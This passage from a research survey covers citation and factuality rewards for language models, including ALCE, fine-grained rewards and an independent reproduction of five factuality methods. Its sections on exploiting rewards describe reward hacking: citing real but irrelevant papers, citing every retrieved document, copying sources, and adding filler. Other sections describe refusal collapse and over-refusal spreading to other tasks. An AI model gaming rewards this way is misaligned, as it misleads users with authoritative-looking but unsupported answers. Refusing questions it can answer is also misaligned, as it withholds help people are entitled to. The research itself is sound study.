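GopherCite can also decline to answer, but training does not reward it for doing so. Instead, it replaces an answer with "I don't know" if the reward model's score falls below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that were good rose from 80% to over 90% on short questions and from 67% to over 80% on explanations. As with a cut-off on stated confidence, a developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

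### Citation recall and citation precision

Human judgments are too slow for online reinforcement learning. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, replaced them with an entailment model, which reads two texts and outputs 1 if the first implies the second and 0 if not. Their benchmark, ALCE, cuts documents into 100-word passages and computes two scores:

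- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their cited passages, read together, support. A sentence without a citation scores 0.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that are useful. A citation scores 0 if the cited passages together fail to support the sentence. It also scores 0 if its passage does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without that one.

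The table applies these rules to an answer about Tennefoss with four sentences and five citations, to passages A to E.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Sentence score | Citation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Orla Tennefoss was born in Bergen in 1891." | A gives Bergen and 1894 | 0 | A: 0 |
| "She led an expedition to Svalbard in 1926." | B describes the expedition and its date; C describes Svalbard's climate | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 |
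| "She studied in Copenhagen and published a field guide to Arctic mosses." | D covers her studies; E covers the guide | 1 | D: 1, E: 1 |
| "She taught herself Russian." | none | 0 | – |

Two of the four sentences are supported, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations are useful, so citation precision is 60%. D and E both count as useful because the third sentence needs both for full support.

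The entailment model matched human judgments on 85.1% of sentences and 77.6% of citations. Its main weakness is that it misses partial support. If passage C had mentioned the expedition without its date, a person would have accepted it as a helpful source, but ALCE would still have scored it 0. Annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant.

In the same paper, Gao and colleagues sampled four ChatGPT answers per question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, recall rose by 8.6 points according to ALCE but by 4.6 points according to human annotators. On ELI5, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points, respectively. Choosing the best of four answers inflated the score, even though it applies much weaker optimization pressure than hundreds of training updates.

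### Credit for each sentence and citation

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's scores into training rewards. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on cited answers by ChatGPT, then trained it with three rewards, each attached to a particular token:

- At the end of the answer, +0.2 for every item on a list of key facts that the answer contains and −0.2 for every item it lacks.
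- At the end of each sentence, +0.2 if the cited passages support it and −0.2 if they don't.
- At the closing bracket of each citation, +0.2 if the passage is useful and −0.2 if it isn't.

Huang and colleagues trained the model on these rewards using PPO with a KL penalty. They also tried rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the best of many sampled answers. Their version builds answers one sentence at a time and keeps the eight best partial answers after each sentence. For comparison, they ran both methods with the same rewards summed into a single score for the whole answer.

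| Model | ASQA: key facts | Citation recall | Citation precision | ELI5: key facts | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40.0% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 13.5% | 50.9% | 47.6% |
| LLaMA after imitating ChatGPT | 35.6% | 74.8% | 68.0% | 12.0% | 49.7% | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, one score | 34.3% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 11.5% | 51.8% | 49.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, separate scores | 36.0% | 76.3% | 72.4% | 11.6% | 51.3% | 51.1% |
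| Both methods, one score | 37.3% | 74.9% | 69.4% | 11.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| Both methods, separate scores | 40.1% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 11.5% | 60.9% | 60.2% |

Models trained with separate reward scores did better than models trained with a single score on almost every measure. The advantage was small for reinforcement learning alone and larger when rejection sampling came first. The best version cited more accurately than ChatGPT on both tests, though it included fewer key facts on ELI5. On QAMPARI, where the answer is a list of names, citation recall and precision stayed around 20%.

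These figures probably overstate the gains, because the entailment model that supplied the rewards also graded the test.

The rewards also conflict with one another. When Huang and colleagues trained with rejection sampling on the key-fact reward alone, citation recall on ASQA was 49.5%, compared with 77.7% with all three rewards. With the citation rewards alone, the share of correct names found on QAMPARI fell from 17.5% to 12.6%.

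They also read 30 answers from the best model and sorted the citation errors by type. Their percentages fit a total of 19 errors. Twelve were misreadings of the cited passages, six were irrelevant citations, and one attributed a correct fact to the wrong passage. Some irrelevant citations appeared when none of the retrieved passages were relevant to the question, and the model answered from memory but cited the passages anyway.

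### Rewards for search and research agents

A search agent answers a question by running several searches, and a deep-research agent writes a long report from what it finds. The program records every document the agent retrieves, so it can check the citations against that record.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a two-part citation reward for research reports. The first part is the share of cited identifiers that match a retrieved snippet, which penalizes invented references. For the second, a language-model judge rates the citations for each claim on recall and precision. Recall is 1 if the cited snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't. Precision is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if not. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

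*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts this reward and gives explicit rules for claims without a citation. The judge decides whether each uncited claim is a factual statement that needs a source. The table shows the resulting scores.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, with full support | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, with partial support | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, relevant source but no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
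| Uncited factual statement | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited transition, summary or reasoning step | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For questions with a known answer, a reward can make credit for citations depend on correctness. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) scores a search agent's work against a citation-aware rubric, a list of criteria for the evidence it gathered. The agent receives that score only if its final answer is right:

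reward = (1 − α) × correct + α × correct × rubric score

"Correct" is 1 or 0, and α sets the weight of the rubric. With α at 0.4, a right answer earns 0.8 if its rubric score is 0.5 and 0.6 if its rubric score is 0. A wrong answer earns 0 however well its citations support it. But checking correctness requires an answer key, which a research report doesn't have.

Zhang and colleagues' search agent collapsed into refusals when abstaining earned a small reward. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the agent failed to find the right documents or found them and reasoned badly, so they add a reward for citing useful documents, as rated by a language model. This gives the agent feedback from its failures too, and the outcome reward can then be used to balance answering and abstaining.

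An agent may also cite a document without having used it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses three rewards to address what it calls tool-call hacking. At each step after the first, the agent gains a point if its citations are well formed, consistent and refer to real documents, and loses a point otherwise. The second reward depends on how the agent's confidence in the evidence changes when the evidence is altered in a random sample of the correctly cited steps. This resembles FARCA's evidence-removal test, but it tests the agent instead of the verifier. The third reward, which is mixed with one for correctness, depends on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. The agent gets no credit for citations or support if it answers without searching.

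In *ATTRICITE* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model reads a passage from a research paper with a citation missing, searches the Semantic Scholar index in at most five actions, and must choose one of the papers it retrieved, so it cannot invent a reference. It is trained with GRPO and gets a binary reward for choosing the paper that the original author cited, so no judge has to decide whether a source supports a sentence. But another paper may support the passage just as well, and the model gets no reward for choosing it.

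### How models can exploit citation rewards

The weakest citation reward checks only whether a source exists. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project for a Stanford course, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions in this way. The model had no search tool and had to recall references from memory. A program looked up each one in two indexes of scholarly papers and computed

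reward = (real − 2 × invented) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references earned −1. On 40 test questions with four answers each, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%. The number of real references rose from 168 to 287, while answers still averaged between seven and eight references.

The reward pushed the model towards papers it remembered well, whether or not they fitted the question. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. Asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject. The trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which earned full credit because they exist.

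The project used one training run per setting, and Goyal chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test questions, so the 8.8-point reduction is probably an overestimate. At the end of training, the reduction was 5.8 points. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama without this training invented 68.5% of its references, a smaller share than the trained model.

Some of the gain may also come from leaving out checkable details. The share of references with a DOI, the permanent identifier of a paper, fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal interprets this as the model learning not to make up identifiers. But the lookup gave a failing score to any reference whose DOI belonged to a different paper, so omitting the DOI could help a reference pass even if nothing else about it improved.

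A model can cite sources for the few statements it can easily support and leave the rest uncited. Goyal's formula penalizes this very little. An answer with ten sentences and one real reference, cited once, scores 1 − 0.09, or 0.91. An answer that cites a source in every sentence, with nine real references and one invented, scores 0.7.

The model would have received an even higher average reward by citing nothing. When a fraction h of the references is invented, the reward for references is 1 − 3h, which is below −1 if h exceeds two-thirds. The trained model still invented more than two-thirds of its references, and its average reward was −1.31, lower than the −1 it would have received without any. It kept citing, perhaps because it rarely or never produced answers without references, which left training few or none to reinforce. As evidence against gaming, Goyal notes that answers with positive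 rewards averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 afterwards, but those averages cover only about three answers before training and four after it.

ALCE and *DEEPRUBRIC* close the basic loophole by scoring uncited facts as 0. The model can respond by deleting those facts, as it can under any reward for precision, or by adding text that needs no source. Suppose a report contains eight well-cited facts and two uncited ones, and the reward averages the claim scores as *DR Tulu* does. Adding ten transitions or summaries, which each score 1 without a source, raises the average from 0.8 to 0.9.

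Zhang and colleagues call it "citation hacking" when an agent cites every document it retrieved to be sure of including the useful ones. Their judge subtracts up to 1 point for irrelevant citations. ALCE scores each citation separately, so one useful passage among ten gives a precision of 10%. The judge in *DR Tulu* instead assesses the relevance of all the snippets cited for a claim as one text, so a claim with one good snippet and nine irrelevant ones could get full marks for both recall and precision.

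ALCE doesn't penalize citing several passages that each support the sentence, because careful writers often cite more than one source and readers may welcome several sources for medical advice. If a reward adds points for every useful citation instead of averaging, this rule lets the model raise its score by adding redundant citations.

The surest way to write a sentence that a source supports is to copy it from the source. Gao and colleagues tested this by submitting retrieved text as the answer to ASQA questions and citing the passage it came from.

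| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Key facts included | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, writing its own answer | 73.6% | 72.5% | 40.4% | 66.6 |
| The top passage, copied whole | 99.4% | 99.4% | 35.1% | 20.8 |
| The first two sentences of the top passage | 98.7% | 98.7% | 18.9% | 67.2 |

The two-sentence copy beats ChatGPT on both citation scores and matches it on fluency, so the problem shows up only when answers are checked for key facts. Huang and colleagues included key facts among their three rewards, but their model still copied more closely from its sources after training. Copying can be right when the wording matters, but a citation reward encourages it even when the passage answers a different question.

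### Why a supported claim can be false

A citation reward measures whether a source supports a claim, but the source itself may be mistaken, fictional or unrepresentative. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, annotators found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful. The original Gopher model, answering without quotations, was truthful 31.0% of the time, although it also gave more uninformative answers.

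GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page that mentions the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The quotations are real and the claims match them. The reward model read only the chosen extract, so it could easily miss signs elsewhere on the page that a source was joking or describing fiction.

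Requiring a quotation also makes some true answers harder to give. Few pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model has little to quote when denying it. Menick and colleagues give the example of the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, which would require evidence about every president's career. They also point out that a model can cite a single study as proof even if several later studies failed to reproduce its result.

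Nakano and colleagues reported better results on TruthfulQA, where WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, more often than those of any GPT-3 model they tested. They credit Bing's filtering of search results and their instructions to annotators to favour trustworthy sources. That suggests the choice of sources matters at least as much as the match between claim and source. Even so, WebGPT claimed in one answer that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also say their training gives the model an incentive to cherry-pick references that annotators will find convincing, and they expect more capable models to make this worse. Citations make an answer look more authoritative, so readers may trust its errors more.

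Better citations don't guarantee more accurate claims. Huang and colleagues tested their models on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions absent from training. The share of sentences that the cited passages supported rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but factual precision, measured by FActScore, rose only from 83.5% to 83.8%.

The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both propose debate as a remedy for cherry-picking. A second model would search for evidence against each claim, so the judge would no longer see only the sources the first model chose. Debate could also help with negative statements. For example, the claim about US presidents would be accepted if the second model found no counterexample.

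## Whether the reported gains hold up in independent tests

Researchers who design a reward usually measure its gains themselves, with a base model, test set and judge they choose. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five factuality methods. They rebuilt each method in its original setup, then used each one to train the same starting model and ran the same tests on the trained models. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results, and on the shared tests no method clearly beat the starting model.

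FLAME and FactAlign train offline on stored answers, while KnowRL, FAITH and the Meta reward (FactGRPO in the study) use online reinforcement learning. FAITH (Dong et al., 2026) samples several answers to each question and uses their consistency to estimate whether the model knows the answer. It adds that estimate to the prompt, trains the model with a reward between −2 and 2 that depends on the estimate, and then corrects answers using retrieved documents.

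### Each method in its own setup

The table compares published results with the study's own. An arrow runs from the model before training to the model after it.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Precision, biographies | 47.9% | 54.2% |
| FLAME | AlpacaEval win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
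| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision, biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, without retrieval | Average change in precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

Amatya and colleagues retrained all the 70-billion-parameter models and found that FLAME's biographies were 2.6 points more precise than those from ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO, compared with the published 5.6 points. But ordinary fine-tuning without DPO scored 53.9%, almost the same as FLAME, so most of FLAME's advantage came from avoiding the loss of precision that ordinary DPO caused. The study did not reproduce the claim that FLAME does this without reducing helpfulness. It used substitutes for the original reward models, which are not public, and the original judge, which OpenAI has retired. These substitutions may explain part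 of the drop in win rate.

The released FactAlign model beat its base model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 190 prompts. It made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims, and its F1@100 was 2.7 points higher. Retraining Gemma-2B without the general preference data used in the original training lowered the score. The original paper also found no gain without that data, so the large published gain depends on more than the sentence-level objective.

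The released KnowRL model's accuracy on attempted questions rose, as the paper reported, but only because the measure excludes refusals. Before training, the model attempted about 449 of 500 questions and got nine right (about 2%). Afterwards it attempted 35 and got two right (about 6%).

Amatya and colleagues also ran the training five times, with and without the warm-up stage, in which the model first learns from worked examples. The learning rate in the released code is ten times the one given in the paper.

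| KnowRL run | Refusals, first fifth of training | Third fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, paper's settings | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Warm-up, released settings | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |
| No warm-up, paper's settings | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| No warm-up, paper's settings, repaired factuality score | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| No warm-up, released settings | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

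The repair in the fourth row corrected a formatting error that had hidden more than half of the facts in the model's reasoning from the factuality score, but it did not prevent the collapse.

No run produced a model that refused selectively. The only model that didn't collapse hardly refused at all, even though refusals earn a higher reward than errors. The warm-up may be responsible, since in one test it cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%, which left few for training to reinforce.

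Amatya and colleagues tested FactGRPO, but their budget limited them to 400 training updates, against about 3,700 in the original. They also trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, whereas the original trained all the model's weights. The reward barely moved during training. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, the fact-seeking prompts from AlpacaEval, while the number of supported claims fell by about a tenth on both. They had predicted a gain far below the published one, and they say a run with a tenth of the original training budget doesn't settle whether the method works.

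**FAITH.** Precision rose on three of four question sets, by at most 1.4 points, and fell slightly on the fourth. The model almost never refused to answer, although the estimator classified between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown to the model. The estimates were informative, since the model answered "known" questions correctly more than twice as often as "unknown" ones, but training did not teach it to act on the estimates.

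### Five methods on one model

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained an adapter for each method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The short questions were 1,000 from SimpleQA and all 817 from TruthfulQA, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The table's figures for wrong answers on SimpleQA are what remains after subtracting right answers and refusals.

| Model | SimpleQA: right | Refused | Wrong | TruthfulQA: right |
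|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 15.4% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 11.7% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 15.5% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 17.0% |

Accuracy alone does not show how often a model answers wrongly instead of refusing. FLAME gave 37 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions and only two fewer right ones, which is an improvement for anyone who prefers a refusal to an error. FactGRPO gave 18 more right answers but 380 more wrong ones.

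The untrained model already refused four in five SimpleQA questions, so a reward for abstaining could change little. KnowRL's original base model refused only one in ten. KnowRL may have made so little difference here because this base model was already cautious.

The long-form tests used about 490 biography prompts and 248 Alpaca-Fact prompts, with responses scored by VeriScore. The table shows the biography results. In its last two columns, a supported claim counts only if a language model also judges it relevant to the prompt.

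| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

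Only two gains over the untrained model were statistically significant. FAITH had higher precision on relevant claims, but its biographies were only about three words long. FactGRPO's F1@20 on relevant claims rose by 1.7 points, but this gain disappears if the second FactGRPO run is added to the pool of models whose claim counts determine K, which raises K from 20 to 23. No method had a significant gain on Alpaca-Fact.

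### Warm-up stages did most of the work

The study also tested each method's model after supervised fine-tuning but before the factuality reward or preference training. The models scored nearly the same as they did after that training, which changed no method's accuracy on short questions by more than 0.7 points and changed precision and F1@K on long answers by less than three points. Online and offline methods did not clearly differ.

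After warm-up alone, FactGRPO's model already refused only 41.6% of SimpleQA questions and got 23.6% of TruthfulQA right, so its errors on short questions come from its warm-up data. FAITH's brevity also comes from its warm-up data, which consists of short answers from question-answering sets. Its average biography shrank from 274 words to three before reinforcement learning began.

Amatya and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage sets the length and format of answers, so the later objective changes little. For FactGRPO, the very short reinforcement learning run is at least as likely an explanation.

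### Rewards that pay for the wrong things

Amatya and colleagues scored each method's answers with the other methods' rewards and found that the rewards did not agree on which answers were better. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's own. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards both scored FLAME's answers above the untrained model's, although FLAME did not beat the untrained model on any benchmark. FactGRPO's reward scored FactGRPO's answers highest only because every other method's answers failed its format check.

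On long-form prompts, only the correctness verdict in KnowRL's reward still varies between answers. The model never writes the tags that the format term checks for, and the factuality term finds Wikipedia pages by title, which an open question doesn't supply.

FactGRPO rewarded filler. When asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model responded that it might have no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model wrote about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67. These examples come from a first run that omitted the relevance term by mistake, but a second run with the term behaved the same way. In that run, the judge preferred the trained model's answer only about a third of the time, which added 0.03 to the average reward.

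The study reports filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and describes it as reward hacking. The reward does rise with the number of filler claims, but the evidence that training produced them is weak. Filler appeared in 36% to 46% of biographies for every method that answered at length, so FactGRPO is at the bottom of the range. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.4 supported claims from the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from FactGRPO's. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 4.0 and 4.4, respectively. After 400 updates, the model had barely begun to use filler to raise its reward, though a full-length run might show much more.

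### How much the measurements move

Each choice in the evaluation changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

- **Relevance.** Giving no credit for irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, for every method that answered at length.
- **Evidence.** Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies a second time, against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points, to 14.0% for the untrained model, because the article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported.
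- **The target K.** For the same biographies from the untrained model, F1@K was 44.2% with a K of 5 and 33.1% with a K of 29.
- **The grader.** Replacing GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the grades on TruthfulQA and raised the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%.
- **Empty answers.** FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10.1% when an answer without claims scored 0, and 78.1% when the average left such answers out.

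Some of these changes shift every model's score by nearly the same amount, so they have little effect on the ranking. FactGRPO had the highest F1@K at every K the study tried. Changing the evidence to Wikipedia did affect the ranking: FactGRPO and FLAME moved from below the untrained model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. The study doesn't list this result among its exceptions, but it is a second sign of a real, small gain from FactGRPO.

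The checker is also inconsistent. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of them. It sometimes accepts things that aren't claims, such as song titles from a list of a singer's releases, and it counted one activist's role as a community leader twice. The test prompts can change too. FactAlign's released code uses a version of LongFact generated in 2026. The same model's scores on this version and the 2024 version differ by about 19 points, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

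### The human audit

Two authors labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They roughly balanced the sample between accepted and rejected claims, and between relevant and irrelevant ones. For each claim they saw the sentence it came from, up to ten search results and, for biographies, up to ten Wikipedia passages. Like VeriScore, the analysis counts a claim as unsupported if the evidence doesn't settle it.

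The two annotators agreed on 78% of the verdicts about web evidence. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. The annotators confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so the evidence did support about a third of the claims it rejected.

This probably makes VeriScore's precision figures too low. If those rates applied to the untrained model's biographies, their precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the rates come from 203 claims across six models and both kinds of prompt, and exclude claims the annotators disagreed on.

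The relevance labels had a similar flaw. The annotators agreed with 99% of the language model's decisions to keep a claim as relevant, but with only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Nearly half of the removed claims may therefore have been relevant, so the drop in precision of 4 to 15 points is an upper limit.

### Claims that remain untested

The comparison covers one 8-billion-parameter model, trained with small adapters and, for most methods, for less time than in the original papers. Each method had one training run, so it's unclear how much of any difference between methods is due to chance. The tests were only in English, and the audit used two annotators, both study authors.

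Some substitutions affect a method's central idea. FLAME is meant to fine-tune a model on its own answers, but the shared comparison used training data from the earlier 70B reproduction, so Llama-3.1-8B learned from answers written by people and by a much larger model. This could teach it unfamiliar facts, which FLAME was designed to prevent.

As a result, several of the original claims have been neither confirmed nor refuted:

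- whether the Meta reward raises precision by about 20 points after full-length training of all the model's weights;
- whether FLAME stays as helpful as ordinary training with its original reward models;
- whether FactAlign's large gain returns when retraining includes the general preference data;
- whether FAITH's full system works. Its paper reports an average gain of about ten points with the retrieval stage and about one without it, and the study left that stage out.

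The study also leaves out the binary retrieval-augmented reward, TruthRL and the newer rewards that use checklists of facts.

Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about differences between the methods' papers and released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by publication. They supplied the data for the retrieval stage, too late for the experiments, and confirmed that they had lost one of the configuration files. The study came out this month, and none of the five teams appears to have published a response yet.

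### Reruns by a competing team

*Only Say What You Know*, a May 2026 paper from Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia, reran the Meta reward and the binary retrieval-augmented reward on five models as baselines for its own method. That method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build its answer from the reliable steps.

The table gives average precision and recall over five sets of long-form prompts, measured by VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

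| Model | Untrained: precision / recall | Meta reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% / 75.0% | 55.5% / 73.4% | 54.9% / 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% / 79.4% | 60.3% / 78.0% | 62.7% / 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% / 79.9% | 64.9% / 81.1% | 63.8% / 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4% / 63.2% | 54.4% / 73.5% | 54.6% / 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% / 67.7% | 63.0% / 80.6% | 62.6% / 81.0% |

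Neither reward raised average precision by more than 2.5 points on any model. Both increased the Llama models' recall by 10 to 13 points, which lifted Llama-3.1-8B's F1 score from 61.5% to about 68%. So the Meta reward made its original model more informative, as its designers reported, but did not produce the large gain in precision they also reported. Amatya and colleagues also found little change in precision with the same reward and model, and in their test the number of supported claims fell.

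The reported and rerun results differ most for the binary reward. The paper that introduced it reported that training raised the precision of Qwen3-8B's biographies by about 30 points, but in the rerun precision fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. For Qwen3-4B, it fell by 3.1 points.

This doesn't refute the original result, because the two training runs may have differed in ways that matter. The paper gives the formulas for both rewards but not the weight of the KL penalty, the weights of the detail and relevance terms, or the number of updates. The original Qwen3-8B run cut the number of claims per biography by more than half, while in the rerun, recall on biographies barely changed, from 65.2% to 66.1%. The rerun model seems to have changed very little overall, as it would with a strong KL penalty or a short run. Teams also have little reason to tune the baselines they compare their own methods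 against. This team's method raised Qwen3-8B's precision to 70.8%, a result that also needs an independent test.

### Side effects on reasoning and helpfulness

Few independent tests have measured side effects. Neither study reports scores for mathematics, programming or following formatting instructions after claim-level training, so the evidence that the binary reward has little effect on those abilities comes from its designers' own tests.

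The evidence on helpfulness comes from the FLAME reproduction, which suggests that factuality-aware training reduces helpfulness at both the fine-tuning and DPO stages. After fine-tuning, the factuality-aware model won 19.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons against the fully trained ordinary model, compared with 26.1% for the model given ordinary fine-tuning. After DPO, FLAME's win rate was 37.7%, or 38.6% with an adjustment for length, where 50% would mean equal helpfulness.

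The side effects of TruthRL's reward are better documented because Gao and colleagues reran it alongside a right-or-wrong reward when they developed KARL. Besides the losses on difficult reasoning tasks, they found that TruthRL's reward made models refuse questions on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The models had trained on factual questions from Natural Questions, so the refusals had spread to a different kind of task.

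| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong | 82.4% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL's reward | 71.9% | 10.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong | 87.6% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL's reward | 83.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |

If the right-or-wrong scores show what each model can do, training with TruthRL's reward led Llama to give about 10 fewer right answers and about 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That is a net loss under the reward's own scoring, since a model that is right 82% of the time should answer nearly every question. Qwen gave about 4 fewer right answers and about 4 fewer wrong ones.
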